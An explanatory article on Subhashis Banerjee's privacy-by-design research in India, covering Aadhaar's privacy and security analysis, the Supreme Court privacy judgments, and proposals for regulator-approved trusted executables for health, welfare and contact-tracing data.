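# Subhashis Banerjee's research on privacy by design and accountable data processing

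## Banerjee, Aadhaar and the right to privacy in India

Subhashis Banerjee is an Indian computer scientist who studies how a state can keep large databases about its residents without being able to misuse them. This approach is usually called privacy by design, because engineers build the protection into a system from the start so that it does not depend only on officials following rules. Banerjee's work on it began in 2016 with Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and has since expanded to health records and electoral rolls.

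Banerjee came to privacy research late in his career. His doctoral thesis, finished in 1989, was on computer vision, which extracts information from images. He taught at IIT Delhi from 1990 to August 2023 and now heads the computer science department at Ashoka University, according to the university's profile *Subhashis Banerjee*. His curriculum vitae, Ashoka University's *BIO-DATA*, lists decades of papers on vision and medical imaging, as well as work with two start-ups whose products include licence-plate readers that traffic departments use in more than 20 cities. He had therefore helped to build surveillance equipment before he began to write about limits on surveillance. IIT Delhi's *Commentaries*, a dated list of his public writing, opens in January 2016 with a note on Free Basics, Facebook's plan to offer free access to a small set of websites. The first version of a long paper on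 Aadhaar follows that August, and most of what he published over the next two years concerned Aadhaar or data protection.

Banerjee wrote nearly all the technical papers with co-authors, most regularly Subodh Sharma of IIT Delhi. On his home page, *Subodh Sharma*, Sharma describes a background in formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that a program behaves as it should) and a more recent interest in security and data privacy. Shweta Agrawal, a cryptographer at IIT Madras, co-wrote the first analysis of Aadhaar. Prashant Agrawal began working on privacy by design in public services as Banerjee's doctoral student and became first author of most of the later papers. Mahabir Jhanwar, a cryptographer at Ashoka, joined for the work on voting and electoral rolls. Malavika Raghavan and Anubhutie Singh, of the Indian policy institute Dvara Research, worked with the IIT Delhi group on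 Agrawal, Singh and colleagues (2020), *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications*, which discusses the law alongside the computer science.

### Aadhaar and the single number

Aadhaar links a unique number to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and basic personal details. It grew partly out of defence policy. *Analysing Aadhaar through the Prism of National Security*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, recounts that after the Kargil intrusions a committee on national security recommended identity cards for villagers in conflict zones, and that the government later decided to extend the scheme to all citizens. By then, welfare had become the main motive. On 28 January 2009, the government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India to run the system.

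The welfare argument for Aadhaar was that it would reduce leakage, which occurs when someone claims subsidised grain or a pension twice, or claims it for a person who does not exist. If every claimant must have a number, and the authority checks each new set of fingerprints and irises against those it already holds, a second enrolment should fail. The designers also planned to let public and private organisations query the Aadhaar database for their own services, through a set of programming interfaces called the India Stack. In the simplest kind of query, an organisation submits a person's number with, say, a fingerprint, and learns whether the two belong to the same person.

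In September 2026, Neelkanth Mishra, the authority's chairman, put the number of such checks at about 100 million a day, with more than 600 organisations using the system and preparations under way for 250 to 300 million a day, according to Prokerala's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

The privacy worry arises because a person's Aadhaar number is the same everywhere. A man whom a public hospital once treated for depression might apply for work at a delivery company. The hospital has a table with his Aadhaar number, diagnosis and visit dates, and the company has one with his Aadhaar number, name and application. Anyone who obtains both tables can match the rows by number, for every applicant at once. Matching by name would be much less reliable, because many people share a name and clerks spell the same one differently. Adding records from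 the tax office, the bank and the ration shop would produce a profile that no single office set out to compile.

Staff at the two desks in this example do ask for the same identity. Punjabi Jagran's *From hotel check ins to gig workers* (2026), a news report in Punjabi, said that paperless Aadhaar checks will gradually replace photocopies of the card in settings that include hospital admission and the vetting of gig workers. Having fewer photocopies improves privacy, but whether the change makes linking easier or harder depends on what each desk stores after the check.

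Banerjee and Sharma (2019), in *Privacy Concerns with Aadhaar*, call this problem the correlation of identities across domains, and they describe a second way the same harm can occur. Each identity check leaves a record, which can reveal when and where the check took place and which service the person was using. The delivery company would not need the diagnosis if it had a log entry from a psychiatric ward on a certain morning.

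A ban on all linking would remedy the problem but would also block useful work. A doctor needs to see what another hospital prescribed, and an epidemiologist may need to follow the same patients across several clinics. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a state can have legitimate reasons to join records, and even to watch its residents for a specific purpose. The difficulty is allowing these uses while preventing the delivery company's.

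### The 2017 judgment

More than 30 petitions challenged Aadhaar in the Supreme Court of India, mainly on the ground that it violated the right to privacy. The text of the Constitution does not name such a right, so the Court asked a separate bench of nine judges to decide first whether it exists. On 24 August 2017, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v Union of India*, all nine held that privacy is a fundamental right under Part III of the Constitution, which protects basic rights against the state.

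The lead judgment also distinguished two elements of privacy. The subjective element is a person's wish to be left alone. The objective element is the set of rules, derived from constitutional values, that define a zone where others ought to leave that person alone. The objective element matters more for the hospital patient because it can protect his diagnosis from the employer even if he never thought to object.

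The Court recognised informational privacy as a part of privacy. Drawing on earlier scholarship, it described this as an interest in keeping information about oneself from spreading and in "controlling the extent of access to information". Control of access is broader than secrecy, since a patient who has told a hospital everything about his illness still has an interest in who else sees that information. The judges also noted that data processing can reveal facts people never meant to disclose. A pharmacy's sales records, for example, might reveal the patient's depression even if the hospital shared nothing.

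The 2017 judgment did not decide whether Aadhaar itself was lawful. India's Supreme Court ruled on that on 26 September 2018, applying a three-step proportionality test that Banerjee and Sharma summarise. The means must be rationally connected to the aim, they must be the least intrusive way to achieve it, and the Court must weigh how far rights suffer. The majority upheld Aadhaar but, on Banerjee and Sharma's reading, struck down most of its uses and confined it to welfare payments and income tax. The dissenting judgment found the whole system unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court of Jamaica relied heavily on that dissent when it struck down a very similar identity law. In India, an amending Act of 2019 again allowed banks and telephone companies to use Aadhaar for customers who volunteer it.

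Computer scientists can contribute to the constitutional argument at the second step of the test, because whether a database is the least intrusive means depends on what other designs are possible. If someone can show a workable system that pays the same pensions and exposes less personal data, the state will find it harder to defend the one it built.

### The principles of data protection

A constitutional right does not specify how a hospital's database administrator should handle personal data, so Agrawal and colleagues turn to the privacy guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, issued in 1980 and updated in 2013. The guidelines' eight principles cover matters ranging from the accuracy of data to a person's right to see and correct their own record. Four ideas, some of them spread over several principles, recur in Banerjee's papers: purpose limitation, data minimisation,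 consent and accountability. The data controller, the body that holds personal data and decides how to process it (here, the hospital), has a duty to respect them.

Purpose limitation is the rule that a controller may use personal data only for the purpose it stated when it collected them. A hospital that collects a diagnosis to treat a patient breaks the rule if it passes the diagnosis to an employer, even if the transfer is secure and the record is accurate. In 2017 the identification authority suspended the mobile operator Airtel's licence to run Aadhaar-based customer checks, alleging that Airtel had used checks on its phone subscribers to open bank accounts for them. Banerjee and Sharma cite the case as an example of an identity check made for one purpose and used for another. The OECD rule allows exceptions with the consent of the person concerned or by the authority of law, and the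 second exception is wide when the controller is part of the state.

Data minimisation means collecting and revealing no more personal data than a task requires. The delivery company needs to know that the applicant is who he claims to be and perhaps that he is fit to ride a motorcycle, but it does not need his medical history. Removing names from a table is a popular but poor shortcut. Research on re-identification has found that an attacker can single out one person by combining a few facts, none of which identifies anyone alone. For example, an employer who knows which days a worker was absent could look for an unnamed patient with appointments on those days.

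Agrawal and colleagues have less confidence in consent than in any other principle, at least when it is the only safeguard. People who value their privacy still give data away, because they cannot foresee the consequences and know far less than the organisation asking. Many Indians are using digital services for the first time and may not realise that their data is being collected. Refusing also often means going without the service. A patient will sign a consent form to be admitted to hospital, and a man who needs a job will let the company see his records, so their consent shows little more than that they signed.

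Accountability makes the controller answerable for following the other principles. It moves the burden from the patient, who cannot inspect the hospital's computers, to the hospital. But somebody has to notice a breach before the hospital can be held to account, and the rejected applicant has no reason to connect the rejection with a hospital stay two years earlier. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the harm from misused data often appears late, is hard to trace to its cause and is hard to express in money even when it causes grave distress. They conclude that a controller's promise to obey the law is insufficient and that the system itself should provide technical guarantees, above all that data will be used only for the stated purpose.

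### Encryption, signatures, proofs and the insider

Cryptography offers several such guarantees, and three of its tools recur throughout Banerjee's work.

Encryption converts data into a form that only those who hold the secret decryption key can read. The sender and recipient may share a single key. In public-key encryption, each party instead publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps private a second key that decrypts those messages.

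A signer computes a digital signature from a document and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer signed exactly this document. If the document is changed afterwards, the check fails. The signer also cannot plausibly deny having signed the original. A signature does not keep the document confidential, and if a signed diagnosis leaks to an employer, the employer can also verify that it is genuine.

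A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the standard example, a customer proves that he is old enough to buy alcohol without revealing his age. The job applicant could similarly prove to the company that a hospital had certified him fit for work, without revealing what the hospital had once treated him for. The method limits what he himself discloses to the company, but the hospital still has his full record.

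That record is exposed to what security researchers call an insider attack, in which people with access to the system, including officials of the body that runs it, misuse the data. If the hospital encrypts its whole database, a thief who steals the disk can't read it. But the system decrypts files for staff who log in, whether they are preparing a file for the doctor or copying it for someone else. A clerk in the records office could therefore pass the diagnosis to a friend in the employer's personnel department at the delivery company, even though the encryption worked perfectly.

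Agrawal and colleagues judge insider attacks to be the biggest threat to privacy in public databases. Staff could quietly examine records, transaction logs and audit trails to profile particular people or groups, perhaps at the behest of influential figures in the state. Less powerful people can also misuse inside access. Banerjee and Sharma cite a 2018 investigation by Rachna Khaira of the *Tribune*, whose headline reported that Aadhaar details could be accessed for 500 rupees in ten minutes. Khaira had bought a working login, which was supplied without anyone having to break encryption.

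Guarding the key more closely offers only limited protection. If the hospital holds both the data and the key, a senior enough official can order the data's decryption. Even if the hospital keeps the key in a secure store, the key has to enter a computer's memory whenever a doctor opens a file, and a compromised operating system, or an administrator who controls it, can copy the key then. The hospital cannot make the key permanently inaccessible, because a record that nobody can decrypt is useless to the patient.

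## 2016–2018: The analysis of Aadhaar and the case for prior control

Aadhaar had the same weakness as the hospital. In *Privacy and Security of Aadhaar*, Shweta Agrawal, Banerjee and Sharma found that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) encrypted its data but kept the keys in its own systems. They wrote the first version in August 2016, when 1,036 million people had enrolled, and published the article in *Economic and Political Weekly* in September 2017.

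The three authors listed the possible misuses of Aadhaar data and compared UIDAI's security measures with each. UIDAI had described these measures without explaining which attacks they would stop, and many critics had argued that any central store of biometrics was unsafe without specifying how anyone would misuse it. The authors wanted provable guarantees that nobody could use the data for an unapproved purpose, but they did not object to the state collecting it.

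### Four threats

Someone with access to Aadhaar's records could identify a person without consent by matching a fingerprint or photograph against the stored ones. Banerjee and his co-authors would allow this in special cases, such as after an accident or a disaster. It is easier to identify someone by the Aadhaar number itself. People have to disclose it to obtain services, so it becomes widely known, and they cannot easily replace it after a leak because it is valid for life. The researchers cite the American Social Security number, which is so easy to find in public and private databases that identity theft is very common.

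Authentication without consent also lets an impostor act in the victim's name. An identity can be public, like a login name, but proving it has to require a secret, like a PIN, and a deliberate act by the owner. Aadhaar accepted a fingerprint or iris scan as proof, although neither is secret. People leave fingerprints on whatever they touch, and a good camera can capture an iris from a distance. Unlike a stolen PIN, a stolen fingerprint cannot be replaced. UIDAI offered five kinds of authentication, and Banerjee and his co-authors considered three of them safe because they included a one-time password. The other two relied on personal details alone or on a biometric alone.

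In an interview with Singh (2018), *Virtual ID is a good beginning; much more remains to be done*, Subodh Sharma described a fraud that is simpler than copying a fingerprint. A woman gives her fingerprint to buy a SIM card. The operator falsely tells her the check failed, asks her to try again, and uses the extra approval to issue a second SIM in her name, which he sells. She never finds out, because UIDAI's answer goes only to the operator. Sharma wanted UIDAI to send its answer to the customer as well.

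The third threat is that organisations could join their records, as when the hospital and the delivery company match their tables by Aadhaar number. UIDAI advised each organisation to use its own identifier with the public, such as a bank account number, and to keep a private table linking those identifiers to Aadhaar numbers. A leak of that table would expose the numbers, and the authors found no guidelines on how to protect it. They proposed instead that UIDAI give each resident a separate identifier for each service, called a virtual identity, with a master number cryptographically hidden inside it. The hospital's identifier and the company's would then have nothing visible in common, and only an authorised body could connect them.

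In their summary for The Wire, an Indian news site, Banerjee and his co-authors were more guarded about how much Aadhaar adds to this risk. They wrote that phone numbers and tax numbers link records just as well, and that ordinary personal details are often enough. Aadhaar mainly makes the matching easy enough for a layman. A virtual identity would therefore do little to protect the hospital patient if both organisations also recorded his phone number.

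In January 2018, after the *Tribune* reported the sale of access to Aadhaar details, UIDAI introduced a 16-digit virtual ID that people could give in place of their Aadhaar number. Speaking for all three authors, Sharma told Singh that this was a good idea but that mobile numbers perhaps needed virtual versions more. An airline could call a customer's virtual number and reach the customer's phone without learning the real number. But UIDAI kept the table that connected virtual IDs to Aadhaar numbers, so virtual IDs did not protect anyone from UIDAI's own staff.

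The authors worried most about insiders. UIDAI's defences seemed reasonable against outsiders. It encrypted biometric data in transit, divided residents' records into 100 partitions and routed all access through a hardware security module, a device that protects keys and keeps an audit trail. But UIDAI also administered the module, so several employees acting together could obtain the keys, alter records and recompute the codes that would otherwise reveal the tampering. The authors also found no clear procedure for approving inspections of the data, or for checking that UIDAI's programs did only what they should. They worked from published documents, so UIDAI may have had internal procedures they could not see.

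### An auditor with part of the key

Shweta Agrawal and colleagues thought that the insider problem could not be solved without an independent third party, under separate administrative control, to act as online auditor and keeper of keys. The auditor would examine every program that might run on the central database and sign the ones it approved. It would also hold part of each crucial decryption key. When a program needed to read a record, the auditor's software would supply that part only after verifying the signature and checking that nobody had altered the program. Any inspection of the data, even for statistics, would need the auditor's digital approval.

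As at the hospital, a skilled administrator could still copy the complete key from memory while the program ran. The article described several defences. Some processors, such as those with Intel's SGX, can run a program in a protected area and prove to a remote party that it has not been altered. Two organisations with different staff could also each hold part of the database and answer queries jointly. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, was far too slow for general use. The article did not combine these tools into a working system or test any of them on Aadhaar.

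Separate control has not become the norm since then. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) compares Aadhaar with a decentralised design and finds that Aadhaar's users still have to trust UIDAI fully.

### The official defence

R. S. Sharma was UIDAI's director general when Sachdeva interviewed him for *We are looking forward to linking Aadhar authentication with MSDG* (2012). Later, as chairman of India's telecoms regulator, he argued that Aadhaar already protected privacy by design. By his account, UIDAI collected only name, gender, age and address apart from biometrics, and the number was random and revealed nothing about its holder. UIDAI answered authentication requests only with yes or no, without knowing their purpose. A biometric check required the holder's participation, and the holder could lock the number against all checks. In eGov's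 *Ram Sewak Sharma*, he added that UIDAI encrypted all data in its data centre and kept the raw fingerprint and iris images offline.

These measures protect against some of the threats. Yes-or-no replies limit what an outside organisation can learn about a person from UIDAI, and the lock prevents authentication without consent for those who use it. For people who do not use the lock, R. S. Sharma's argument holds only if nobody can copy a fingerprint or misuse a genuine one. Making the number random does not stop anyone from joining records, because two tables can be matched on it whether or not its digits mean anything. Encryption and offline storage keep out hackers but do not constrain staff who control the keys.

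Not knowing the purpose of a check does help protect against insiders, since the logs reveal less. But according to *Privacy Concerns with Aadhaar*, it also means nobody can tell whether an organisation has reused an approval for something else, as in the Airtel case. Banerjee and Subodh Sharma call this "self-imposed blindness".

In July 2018, R. S. Sharma published his own Aadhaar number to show his confidence in the system. According to the Jackson School of International Studies' *The Aadhaar Card*, people used it to find personal information about him, and someone made a fake card that Amazon and Facebook's advertising service accepted. The episode illustrates the risks of a number that so many other organisations recognise, though it is little evidence of how secure UIDAI's database is.

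### The argument for prior control

In January 2018, Banerjee (2018), in *Authorisation and access control architecture as a framework for data and privacy*, extended the case from Aadhaar to personal databases in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably trace many of the harms that misused data cause.
2. A law that relies on detecting breaches and punishing them needs someone to trace those harms.
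3. Such a law will therefore fail to protect people from much of the misuse.
4. A system must therefore control access in advance, as well as punishing the breaches that come to light.

Banerjee's example is a woman who loses her job after someone reads her medical data without authorisation. Her employer gives another reason, and it may be impossible to know the real one. Following the legal scholar Daniel Solove, Banerjee thinks Kafka describes her situation better than Orwell does, because an opaque bureaucracy has made a decision about her and she does not know what information it used.

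The second premise is the weakest. Even if nobody can establish why she lost her job, a reliable log could show that someone had opened her file, and the law could punish that access in itself. The argument is stronger when combined with the Aadhaar article's finding that insiders may be able to falsify records without leaving a trace. Banerjee's evidence that detection has failed is also weak. He cites identity theft in the United States and the largely unchecked growth of Google and Facebook, and he dismissed the enforcement of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, before it took effect.

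He was equally doubtful about the protections such laws usually offer. People tire of requests for consent and click "I Agree" without reading, and consent has little role where the state makes participation compulsory, as with income tax. Banerjee would keep consent but make the data controller responsible for protecting people's rights, whatever they had agreed to.

He supported purpose limitation but opposed applying it rigidly. A hospital cannot list every future use when it collects a record, and machine learning keeps producing new uses. He wanted a regulator to consider each new purpose. If no legitimate state interest covered it, the controller would have to ask for consent again and offer to delete the data of anyone who refused.

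Banerjee doubted that the GDPR's right to explanation, which would let people ask why an automated system made a decision about them, would help. Predictive programs mostly find correlations and rarely support reasoning about causes, so their explanations would probably be empty unless experts had audited the program and its data. People who do not know that a program has harmed them also will not ask for an explanation in time.

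### How a request for data would work

Banerjee and Sharma (2018), in *Protecting data privacy*, give the example of a study on why so many people in India are stunted. The researchers need to link people's health records to their families' purchases of subsidised food. Under Banerjee's proposed scheme, each database would use a different virtual identity for the same person. It would store no names or addresses, because these could be used to match records despite the different identities. A central office would guard the table linking the identities.

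The researchers would first apply to the regulator of each database. The regulators would decide, based on law or consent, who could read which data and for what purpose, and would encode those access rights so that a computer could check them. They would also audit the analysis program and digitally sign the approved version. In its later designs, the group calls such a program a trusted executable.

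When the researchers ran the program, it would present its authorisation to an online regulator, meaning one that takes part in the running system. The regulator's computer would check in real time that the authorisation was valid and that the program was the signed one. If an official had altered the program to copy individual records, the signature would no longer match and the regulator would refuse access. Neither the regulator nor the data controller could access the data without the other.

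Both would keep non-repudiable logs, so neither could later deny its own entries. If a ministry erased an access from its log, the regulator would still have a copy. Finally, the system would automatically notify each person, through a private channel, of the outcome of any access to their data, which would at least give the woman who lost her job a reason to ask questions.

Banerjee wrote that the technology for all this existed, but in support he cited the 2017 article, which he described as preliminary. Under the scheme, a regulator and a ministry could still collude, and a doctor who had read a file for good reason could still tell an employer what it contained. Auditing every program would take many skilled people. Banerjee suggested that, to build that capacity faster, private companies could have their own independent regulators, while bodies such as UIDAI and the tax authority would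 answer to a central one.

### The Srikrishna committee

Banerjee wrote the paper as a submission to a committee that the government had set up in July 2017, under former Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna, to propose a data protection law. The committee already knew the group's work; IIT Delhi's *Some press coverage of the Aadhaar privacy paper* includes the committee's white paper. Banerjee (2018) condensed the submission in *Architecture for privacy*, which the *Indian Express* published on 5 May 2018, according to Ashoka University's *Privacy and security in large public service applications*.

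In July 2018, the committee submitted its report, *A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, and a draft bill. Banerjee (2018), in *Comments on the draft data protection bill*, welcomed the plan for an independent data protection authority and the decision to regulate the government as well as companies. But the committee relied on penalties after violations and set no standards for access control or protection against insiders. It also suggested that UIDAI should both run and regulate Aadhaar, although the 2017 article had called for separate control. Banerjee thought the committee should also have worked out what the state and private companies needed personal data for, since nobody can judge a limit on the use of data without knowing what it is used for. He was still dissatisfied with the bill that became the 2023 data protection law.

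### Identity checks without fingerprints

Failures of Aadhaar could do more immediate harm than a loss of privacy. In *Aadhaar needs to pass a stringent welfare test*, Banerjee (2017) responded to the death of an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand who had starved, allegedly because problems with Aadhaar linking had deprived her of subsidised food. He considered the effect on welfare a more important test of the system than privacy.

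In September 2018, Banerjee and Sharma proposed an identity check for ration shops that needed neither a fingerprint match nor an internet connection, in *An offline alternative for Aadhaar-based biometric authentication*. The customer carries a QR code containing a photograph and a few personal details, with an official digital signature. The shop's device verifies the signature, and the shopkeeper compares the photograph with the customer's face. The device then takes a live photograph, stores it with the one from the QR code, and records the shopkeeper's decision. If the faces match, the sale goes ahead, the device issues a receipt, and the customer confirms the transaction on video. The device uploads the encrypted record when it next has a connection, and auditors examine a random sample of the records.

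An honest customer would lose rations only if the shopkeeper misjudged their face, and a shopkeeper who lied would leave evidence. The scheme relies on audit after the event, which Banerjee had judged inadequate for databases. But here a tamper-proof device records the whole disputed transaction, whereas someone who secretly reads a medical file may leave nothing to examine. The scheme's drawback is a large new collection of photographs and videos of welfare claimants, which would itself need strict access control.

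Part of the idea was already in use in UIDAI's own signed QR code, launched in April 2018. Banerjee had helped in the early design discussions for it. The code provides a name, address and photograph without the Aadhaar number, according to Biometric Update's *Indian government considering QR code-based offline Aadhaar customer verification for bank services*.

### The response to the 2018 judgment

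Two days after the offline proposal appeared, the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one, within the limits described earlier. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote the majority opinion in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others* (2018), and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented. In *A Judgment Without Aadhaar*, Banerjee (2018) thought both judges had misunderstood the technology.

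The majority accepted that biometrics made each enrolment unique and disregarded false matches. Chandrachud rejected the method because it was probabilistic, although, as Banerjee pointed out, secure internet connections also depend on probabilistic steps. The important issue was the error rate. A study that the petitioners submitted had projected false matches at about 1%, a rate that would have made enrolling 1.2 billion people impossible. UIDAI supplied no data from controlled experiments on this rate, and the Court did not ask for any. Ifri's *Questions of Fact* (2018) attributes such difficulties largely to public interest litigation, which makes the Supreme Court a court of first instance and requires it to examine facts without suitable tools.

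Banerjee was more troubled by false rejections at the ration shop, which deny people food they have an unconditional right to, than by false matches at enrolment, which a cheat would find hard to exploit. He therefore found the majority's decision to keep biometric authentication "baffling".

On privacy, Banerjee thought Chandrachud had overstated how much Aadhaar added to the risk of joining databases, while the majority had assumed that access control was foolproof. The majority wanted UIDAI to delete records of identity checks after six months. Banerjee objected that this would hamper audits, and preferred strict rules on who could read the records.

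The judges also disagreed about who had to prove that Aadhaar was the least intrusive means available. The majority put the burden on the petitioners, and Chandrachud put it on the government. Banerjee thought neither side could have met it. The petitioners had suggested smart cards without explaining how the process would work, and nobody had set out an alternative in enough detail for the Court to compare it with Aadhaar.

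## 2020–2021: A design in which only approved programs can read personal data

In June 2020, Agrawal and colleagues developed prior control into a general design for public databases. As in the 2018 proposal, a regulator approves programs in advance and decides on each request as it arrives. The new paper describes how this can work when the data are kept in encrypted form on the data controller's own machines.

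### Why existing techniques are not enough

Agrawal and colleagues first considered whether established privacy techniques could protect personal data on their own. Anonymisation fails for records with many fields, because the noise needed to hide people also makes the data useless. A hospital could instead keep its records on its own server and answer only statistical questions, but an attacker can combine the answers. Suppose the hospital reports 41 patients with depression, and 40 when the question leaves out everyone born on a certain day. If only one patient was born that day, the attacker learns that this patient has depression.

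Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a general version of this. An attacker who asks not many more than *n* random questions can reconstruct almost all of a database of *n* rows, unless the answers contain errors on the order of √*n* or larger. For a million patients, that means errors of around a thousand. The server cannot simply refuse dangerous combinations of questions either, because working out which combinations are safe is computationally intractable in general.

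Differential privacy is a more careful way of adding noise. It limits how much any one person's record can affect an answer. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. In the standard definition, a randomised method M of answering questions must satisfy, for every set S of possible answers:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, adding the patient's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The protection weakens with more questions: ten such answers together have an ε of 1, so the record can make that set of answers up to 2.7 times as likely. It also weakens for groups. Adding the records of a hundred people can make a single answer up to about 22,000 times as likely, which is practically no protection. Agrawal and colleagues thought this a serious gap, because someone can target a community without identifying any of its members.

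Differential privacy also does not prevent inference. If the data show that depression is common among night-shift workers, an employer may turn away a night-shift worker whose record was never in the database. Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can rule out all such inferences when the attacker has outside knowledge. Differential privacy also adds noise, which makes it unsuitable when a doctor needs a patient's exact dose.

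Computing on encrypted data was still too slow in 2020, and it required engineers to rebuild their applications. Arguably a bigger problem than speed is that the cryptography doesn't restrict what the data is used for. For example, secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. A hospital and a delivery company could use it to find out which job applicants had been treated for depression, and the cryptography would not prevent this.

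Other researchers had built systems that check the purpose of a request, but these mostly infer the purpose from the requester's role, so they would allow a doctor to look up a neighbour. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that these techniques could help only within a larger system that stops unlawful processing before it starts.

### Trusted executables

The basic unit of their system is the trusted executable, a data-processing program that the data controller writes and a regulator audits and approves. It has declared channels for input and output, and must have four properties:

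- Runtime environment: the program runs on the data controller's machines, but the controller cannot modify it.
- Authentication: the regulator can verify, while the program is running, that it is the approved version.
- Integrity: nobody can interfere with the program except by sending data through its declared inputs.
- Confidentiality: nobody can learn anything about what the program is doing except from its declared outputs.

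The regulator would also publish every approved program so that outsiders could examine it.

The most direct way to get these properties is to use trusted hardware, such as the Intel SGX processors mentioned in the 2017 Aadhaar article. The processor reserves a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even the operating system cannot read. This prevents an administrator from copying a key from memory while a program is using it.

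The regulator has no physical access to the machine, so it uses remote attestation to check what is running in the enclave. The processor computes a hash of the enclave's contents, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single instruction. It signs the hash together with a public key that the enclave has just generated. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If the hashes match, the regulator uses the enclave's public key to set up a secure channel and sends the decryption key through it.

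### How a doctor opens a record

In the paper's main example, a patient has a master health identity and derives a separate virtual identity from it for each hospital or doctor. Anonymous credentials, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the 1980s, let the patient use a certificate issued to one of these identities under another. For example, if a hospital certifies a man as fit for work under his hospital identity, he can convert the certificate into an equally valid one under the identity that a delivery company knows. The hospital cannot see where he uses it, and the company cannot find his hospital record, even if the two pool their data. He cannot invent a certificate, because the conversion works only on a genuine one issued to another of his own identities.

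When a doctor wants to see a patient's data, the system works as follows:

1. The patient consults the doctor and signs a consent using a virtual identity. The regulator's system verifies the signature and records that this patient has consulted this doctor.
2. The doctor's program requests a particular type of data, such as the patient's age, sex, medical history and MRI scan.
3. The regulator checks by remote attestation that the program is an approved one.
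4. The regulator checks that this program may receive this type of data. The name of the type is part of the encryption, so a program that asks for a harmless type gets a key that won't open a sensitive one.
5. An identity authority, which can be separate from both the hospital and the regulator, confirms who the doctor is.
6. If the consent and every other condition hold, the regulator sends the key. The program decrypts the data inside the enclave and shows the doctor only the approved output.

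A records clerk who wanted to copy the file for a friend at the delivery company would have only encrypted data. An altered program would fail at step 3, and the approved program would deny the clerk access because the patient never consulted the clerk.

The regulator's decision combines static rules with dynamic facts. A static rule expresses a stable legal requirement, such as that a doctor may read a patient's history only if the patient has consulted that doctor. The dynamic facts are whether this patient has consulted this doctor, whether the permission has expired and whether any authority has to approve. If a patient withdraws consent, only the facts change. The arrangement also reflects the authors' doubts about consent, since the patient chooses only to see a doctor and the law determines what follows from that choice.

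Before approving any program, the regulator must assess whether the processing is lawful and how much its inputs and outputs could reveal. It must also confirm that the program requests permission before reading each item, and that it encrypts and minimises what it releases. For an AI program, the regulator must also assess fairness and the risk of discrimination. A model that predicts missed appointments, for example, might leak no personal data but still give poorer patients lower priority. Agrawal and colleagues thought people would have to make this judgement because software could not.

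### Welfare payments and contact tracing

The same design could protect welfare payments. Under India's Direct Benefit Transfer scheme, a ministry prepares a payment file that lists recipients by Aadhaar number. The National Payments Corporation of India looks up each person's bank, and the bank matches the number to an account. Anyone who obtains the file learns who receives welfare, along with their Aadhaar numbers, which many other databases also use. In the proposed version, each recipient has two unlinkable identities, one for welfare and one for the bank, and gives the payments corporation an encrypted record connecting them. Only an approved program, under a financial regulator's control, can read that record and route the payment.

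The second design is for a compulsory contact-tracing app. Every few minutes, each phone records its location and the time under a virtual identity, signs and encrypts the record, and shares it with nearby phones over Bluetooth. Every few hours, it uploads the records it has made and received. When someone tests positive, a medical worker sends a signed report to the central server. An approved program there finds everyone whose path came close enough to the patient's in space and time, and another looks up their phone numbers and warns them. Agrawal and colleagues thought many existing apps had given up too much by avoiding central collection, since health authorities could use location data to find hotspots.

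Banerjee and Subodh Sharma were much more sceptical about the app India actually had, Aarogya Setu. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, the app recorded users' locations every fifteen minutes and colour-coded people by the risk they posed. Banerjee, Raman and Sharma (2020), in *On the proportionality of Aarogya Setu*, argued that nobody had shown it worked. Their article drew on an affidavit supporting a petition in the Kerala High Court, according to IIT Delhi's list of Banerjee's commentaries.

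The virus was thought to spread directly between people within about two metres of each other, but GPS is often wrong by tens of metres. Bluetooth signals pass through walls that stop the virus, and a human body can block them when people stand close together in a queue. The government had published no rates of false alarms or missed contacts. Banerjee and colleagues also found that the app protected privacy weakly. Each phone seemed to keep one fixed identifier, whereas most comparable apps changed theirs regularly, and users had to trust the central server completely. They concluded that the app "does not appear to be proportionate".

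Most of the objections about accuracy apply equally to the group's own design, which relies on the same GPS and Bluetooth signals. Keeping a location secret in an enclave does not make it more accurate. The two positions are consistent only because the 2020 paper assumes someone has already established that an application is useful and proportionate, and explicitly sets aside whether contact-tracing apps are effective. The commentary concludes that nobody had established this for Aarogya Setu.

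The remedies also differ. In April 2020, in *Apps for COVID*, Banerjee, Raman and Sharma had suggested a simple voluntary app that would keep a list of contacts on the phone and let an infected user decide whether to tell them. A voluntary app made sense in a country without data protection standards, where officials had leaked the names of quarantined people on WhatsApp. The compulsory version assumes a trustworthy regulator, which India did not have.

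Kapoor (2023), in *Operationalizing Privacy by Design*, was milder about the official app, finding that it embodied privacy by design "only averagely".

### The case for national health records

In August 2020, the government announced the National Digital Health Mission to connect health records across India. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *On health data architecture design*, argued that its planners had not worked out what the records were for. The paper became a chapter in *Private and Controversial*, a book on health and privacy in India edited by Smriti Parsheera. According to Parsheera's summary, they criticised the plan for not being grounded in real uses and feasibility studies.

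The chapter returns to stunting, which periodic surveys have not explained, and suggests that following individual mothers and children through pregnancy, birth and immunisation might help. But nobody can weigh that benefit against the loss of privacy until a planner specifies which analyses to run, which data they need, how often to collect them and how errors would affect the results.

The authors also rejected the claim that the mission protected privacy by keeping records where they were collected. Privacy depends on who can read the records and what happens to them afterwards, and a hospital's own staff can misuse data that never leave the building.

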